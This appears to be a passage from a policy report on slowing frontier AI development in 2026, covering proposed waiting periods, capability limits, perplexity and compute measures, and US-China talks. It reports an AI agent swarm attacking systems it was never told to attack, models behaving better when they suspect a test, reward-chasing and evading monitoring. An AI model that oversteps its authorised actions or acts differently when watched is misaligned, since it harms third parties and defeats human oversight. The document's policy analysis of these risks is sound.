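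A measure like this can be worth its cost even if a short transition is unlikely. Suppose the payment system costs $2 billion, and not having it would cause $100 billion of avoidable hardship in a three-year transition. The system is then worth building if the chance of such a transition is above 2%, even if it has no other use. Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any precaution, because a large enough disaster outweighs any cost. The money could also be spent on other things, and poorly designed regulation can do harm that nobody measures, such as discouraging useful research.

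Other measures should wait for evidence. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments base policy on jobs and education on effects they can observe, such as layoffs and falling wages. This works only if governments prepare the response in advance. Suppose the statistics take three months to appear, a new law takes a year and the programme takes six months to set up. Help would arrive after 21 months, more than half of a three-year transition but about a sixth of a ten-year one. If the law and the programme already existed, the delay would be about three months.

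Sarma and colleagues are cautious about automatic triggers. AI has already crossed thresholds that once seemed remarkable, such as passing professional exams, without any dramatic change in policy. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, and people argue about what it means once AI crosses it. These problems are most serious for triggers based on tests of what AI can do. Employment is easier to measure, and the US already extends unemployment benefits automatically in states where unemployment is high enough.

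Overall labour force participation is a poor trigger because it falls as the population ages, with or without AI. The employment rate among people aged 25 to 54 avoids most of that problem, but it would miss the 300 young people in the earlier example who were never hired. A government could therefore also track how many people under 25 find a first job in the occupations most exposed to AI.

An ordinary recession could set off either trigger. That would be acceptable for income support, because people who lose their jobs in a recession need money too. But a recession would be a bad reason to close university courses, which take years to rebuild. The harder a measure is to reverse, the more evidence a government should have that AI is the cause.

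Zvi Mowshowitz warns against plans that work only if human-level AI arrives on a particular date. A health ministry that had followed Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists would now have too few. A ministry that assumes AI will change nothing before 2050 could be paying for training that loses its value before the students qualify. Ministries could instead keep training doctors while making it easier for them to change specialty, which would be useful whether AI arrives early or late.

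## Whether the transition could be lengthened on purpose

Many forecasts made in 2026 assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so the date of human-level AI depends partly on what companies and governments choose to do. Since the summer, leaders of several AI companies have called for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced models become more capable.

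Slowing AI progress without stopping it could lengthen the transition a good deal. Suppose AI has automated AI research but still needs three years of progress at the ordinary pace to outdo experts at nearly everything. Slowing from the pace METR estimated at Anthropic to the ordinary pace would add 17 months.

### What the proposals would limit

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

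Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to employees'. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on unchecked progress. The Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) notes that the US government might have to waive antitrust law to allow such an agreement. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

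In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlined a US law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a company that trained a new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, and an agency could extend the wait.

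A wait like this matters more as AI gets faster at building its successor. If a new model needs three months to help build the next, a 75-day wait stretches each generation to about five and a half months. If it needs two weeks, the wait stretches each generation to about three months, roughly six times as long as it would otherwise take. A company could not complete five generations in a year, however good its AI became. But the company could keep using the previous model during the wait, and each generation could be a bigger step than the last.

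On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, because AI far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The test for the first limit would be whether people can still monitor what the models do. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Unlike a waiting period, which always ends, such a limit could hold AI below human level for as long as the safeguards were missing.

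The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, after the year in which the AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher.

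| Measure | What it limits | Who checks | What happens on breach | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own rule | Use of a new frontier model in capabilities research for 14 days | Anthropic, with outside evaluators | No legal penalty | In force |
| Amodei's proposed law | The same use, for 60 to 90 days | Evaluators and a government agency | Existing liability for harm would continue | Proposed |
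| OpenAI's limits | Models above an agreed capability level | Not settled | Not settled | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Growth in capabilities, if the government requires it | Government evaluators | Government could block dangerous models | Discussion draft |

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, supports Amodei but expects research to continue at its present speed. He suggested that companies could delay releasing new capabilities to the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This could lengthen the transition, because firms can't replace staff with a model that isn't on sale yet, but it would not delay human-level AI in the laboratory. When firms did get a new model, it might be a much bigger improvement on the previous one.

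### How to measure what is being limited

Any limit needs a measure of capability or of the resources that produce it. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. The model reads a passage it has not seen and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the log-perplexity over N tokens, also called pretraining loss, is

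−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* gives prediction scores, where lower is better, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to solve long-standing mathematical problems. If the scores use natural logarithms, the models typically gave the correct token a probability (geometric mean) of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Small improvements in prediction have therefore come with large gains in ability. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know which ones, and this is one argument for stopping to check before models reach that range.

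Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses that he acknowledges. Companies test on different text, so their perplexity scores are hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, since no model could predict text perfectly. Perplexity also leaves out gains that come after pretraining, such as those from step-by-step reasoning.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, concentrated on that last weakness in his reply of 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but an incomplete basis for a limit. He compared OpenAI models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures:

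| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 equals about a year and a half of progress at 15 points a year, but almost none of it appears in the loss.

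Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic's tests give this worry some support. Its models with more pretraining had lower automated misalignment scores, with 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2 compared with 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5. But models are getting better at recognising tests, so the larger ones may behave better only when they suspect they are being tested.

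Companies could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter "Z". A company that trained its model not to use it would get a worse perplexity score on ordinary text while losing hardly any useful ability. They work at the AI Futures Project, which published its own plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July, including proposals for domestic regulation. They think a simple perplexity limit would be good, but less good than other ways of pacing, and could be part of a better system.

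**Limits on computing power.** Chips are easier to count than capabilities, but a cap on the computing power used to train each model would weaken as software improved. If software efficiency doubled every year, a company could increase its effective compute eightfold in three years without exceeding the cap. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a threshold at that level would have missed them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that, for this reason, a METR staff member, speaking personally, prefers perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compute alone.

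A cap on the computing power that companies use for research would also slow the search for more efficient software. The size of the slowdown depends on whether extra labour can make up for scarce experiments. Suppose AI has made researchers twelve times as productive and a government halves their research compute. Under Greenblatt's formula from earlier, software progress falls from 3.9 to 2.9 times its old pace. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, it falls from 2.0 to about 1.1 times, which almost cancels AI's contribution. Uncertainty about how well labour can replace compute therefore makes both the effect of this cap and a runaway acceleration hard to forecast.

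Someone would have to decide which research counts, because safety researchers also need computing power and a company could label an experiment as safety work when it also improves capabilities. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute, how much research AI leads, and how well people oversee AI agents. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute went to safety in one week of July.

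Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests run after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI speeds up research. Together, these would be much harder to game than any one measure. But companies would have more to argue about if one measure crossed a limit and the others did not, so they would need to agree beforehand on which measure decides.

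### The case against slowing down

A slowdown would delay cures and other benefits. Amodei takes this seriously, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he wants capabilities to grow more slowly, not stop growing, and doctors and scientists could keep using the models they already have. Clinical trials would take years in any case. Patients would still be harmed if their treatment depended on a discovery that requires a better model, and nobody can yet say how many such patients there would be.

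Some critics think speed limits are premature or unworkable. According to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he prefers pacing to a pause, and the investor David Sacks has pointed to product liability as an alternative. In *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026), the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie says that people who think they can control the speed are deluding themselves, and he doubts that new rules to reduce funding would do much good.

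Amodei agrees that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models could not act as agents and researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of later models. Today's models do have the faults that safety researchers need to study. Amodei wants to keep liability, but courts usually act after harm, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe. Liability could still make companies more careful about smaller risks.

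Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that under Amodei's plan the largest companies would write the rules and the regulator would escape scrutiny. A waiting period would hurt the leading companies most, because it would delay their new models. But a government agency that could extend the wait indefinitely would have great power over them, so a law would need to say what evidence justifies an extension and who can overrule the agency.

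**Rivals who do not slow down.** According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected Amodei's call in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei accepts part of Trump's reasoning. If American companies slow down by more than their lead, he expects Chinese projects to overtake them.

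ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the US leads China by six to seven months, and would lead by 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow American ones closely. Chinese companies train on American models' answers and copy methods that American companies have shown to work. A slowdown in the US would leave them less to copy, so they would slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that the US would lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if American computing power were limited.

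This is a strong reply to the claim that any slowdown hands the lead to China, but it gives less support to Amodei's hope of an extra year or two. By his own rule, a lead of six or seven months allows a slowdown of about that length, or perhaps up to a year if Chinese companies depend heavily on following the leaders. Two years would probably require either China's cooperation or export controls that made the lead much longer.

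American politicians may also never consider the lead long enough. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the US had to be, and none had a clear answer. They tended to count Chinese strengths that have little to do with the most advanced models. A government that wanted to use its lead for pacing could avoid this by deciding in advance how large a lead is enough.

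### What the US and China agreed

In September the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement (Voice of America,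 *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

The talks therefore did not settle which measure a pacing agreement would use, where the limit would be set, or how each country would inspect the other's data centres. They did show that both leaders were willing to discuss AI safety, which neither government's first response to Amodei had suggested.

### What happens when a limit ends

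A limit on AI development could speed up later progress if companies stockpiled chips and ideas while it lasted. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's concern that companies would use a limit on pretraining to look for better ways to train models.

Suppose a company's computing power triples every year, and an agreement forbids larger training runs for two years but lets the company keep buying chips. When the agreement ends, the company can train a model with nine times as much computing power. If software efficiency has also doubled each year, effective compute jumps 36-fold at once. The company would soon catch up to about where it would have been without the limit, and society would have to adapt to two years of progress in a few months.

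The two years would still have been useful if researchers had spent them making AI safer and governments had prepared for the jump. Raising the limit in steps would avoid most of that jump. If the permitted size of training runs tripled every six months after the freeze, the company would take another two years to return to its old trend in computing power. OpenAI's proposal for successive limits could work this way. Limits on research compute and chip purchases would leave less of a backlog, although researchers could still think of new methods and test the best ones later.

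### What companies and governments have done so far

Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, they agreed to develop safety standards, but no court can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The accord doesn't limit AI capabilities. None of the congressional proposals had become law by 4 December.

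Companies have taken some steps on their own. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and has begun working with embedded evaluators. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic waits 14 days before using it for capabilities research.

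Outsiders can't easily check these steps. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and that the company alone decides when to resume. But Anthropic had also used its share prospectus to disclose a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes there was some delay. Embedded evaluators could verify later delays if they saw the schedules, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says companies have so far given them less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

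Evaluators' access would not be enough without penalties for violations. Karpf (2026) notes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors, whom Amodei takes as the model for embedded evaluators, have influence because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds that Anthropic has broken its 14-day rule can report it, but no law requires the company to stop. The delays announced so far last weeks or months at individual companies, and each company could end its own at any time.
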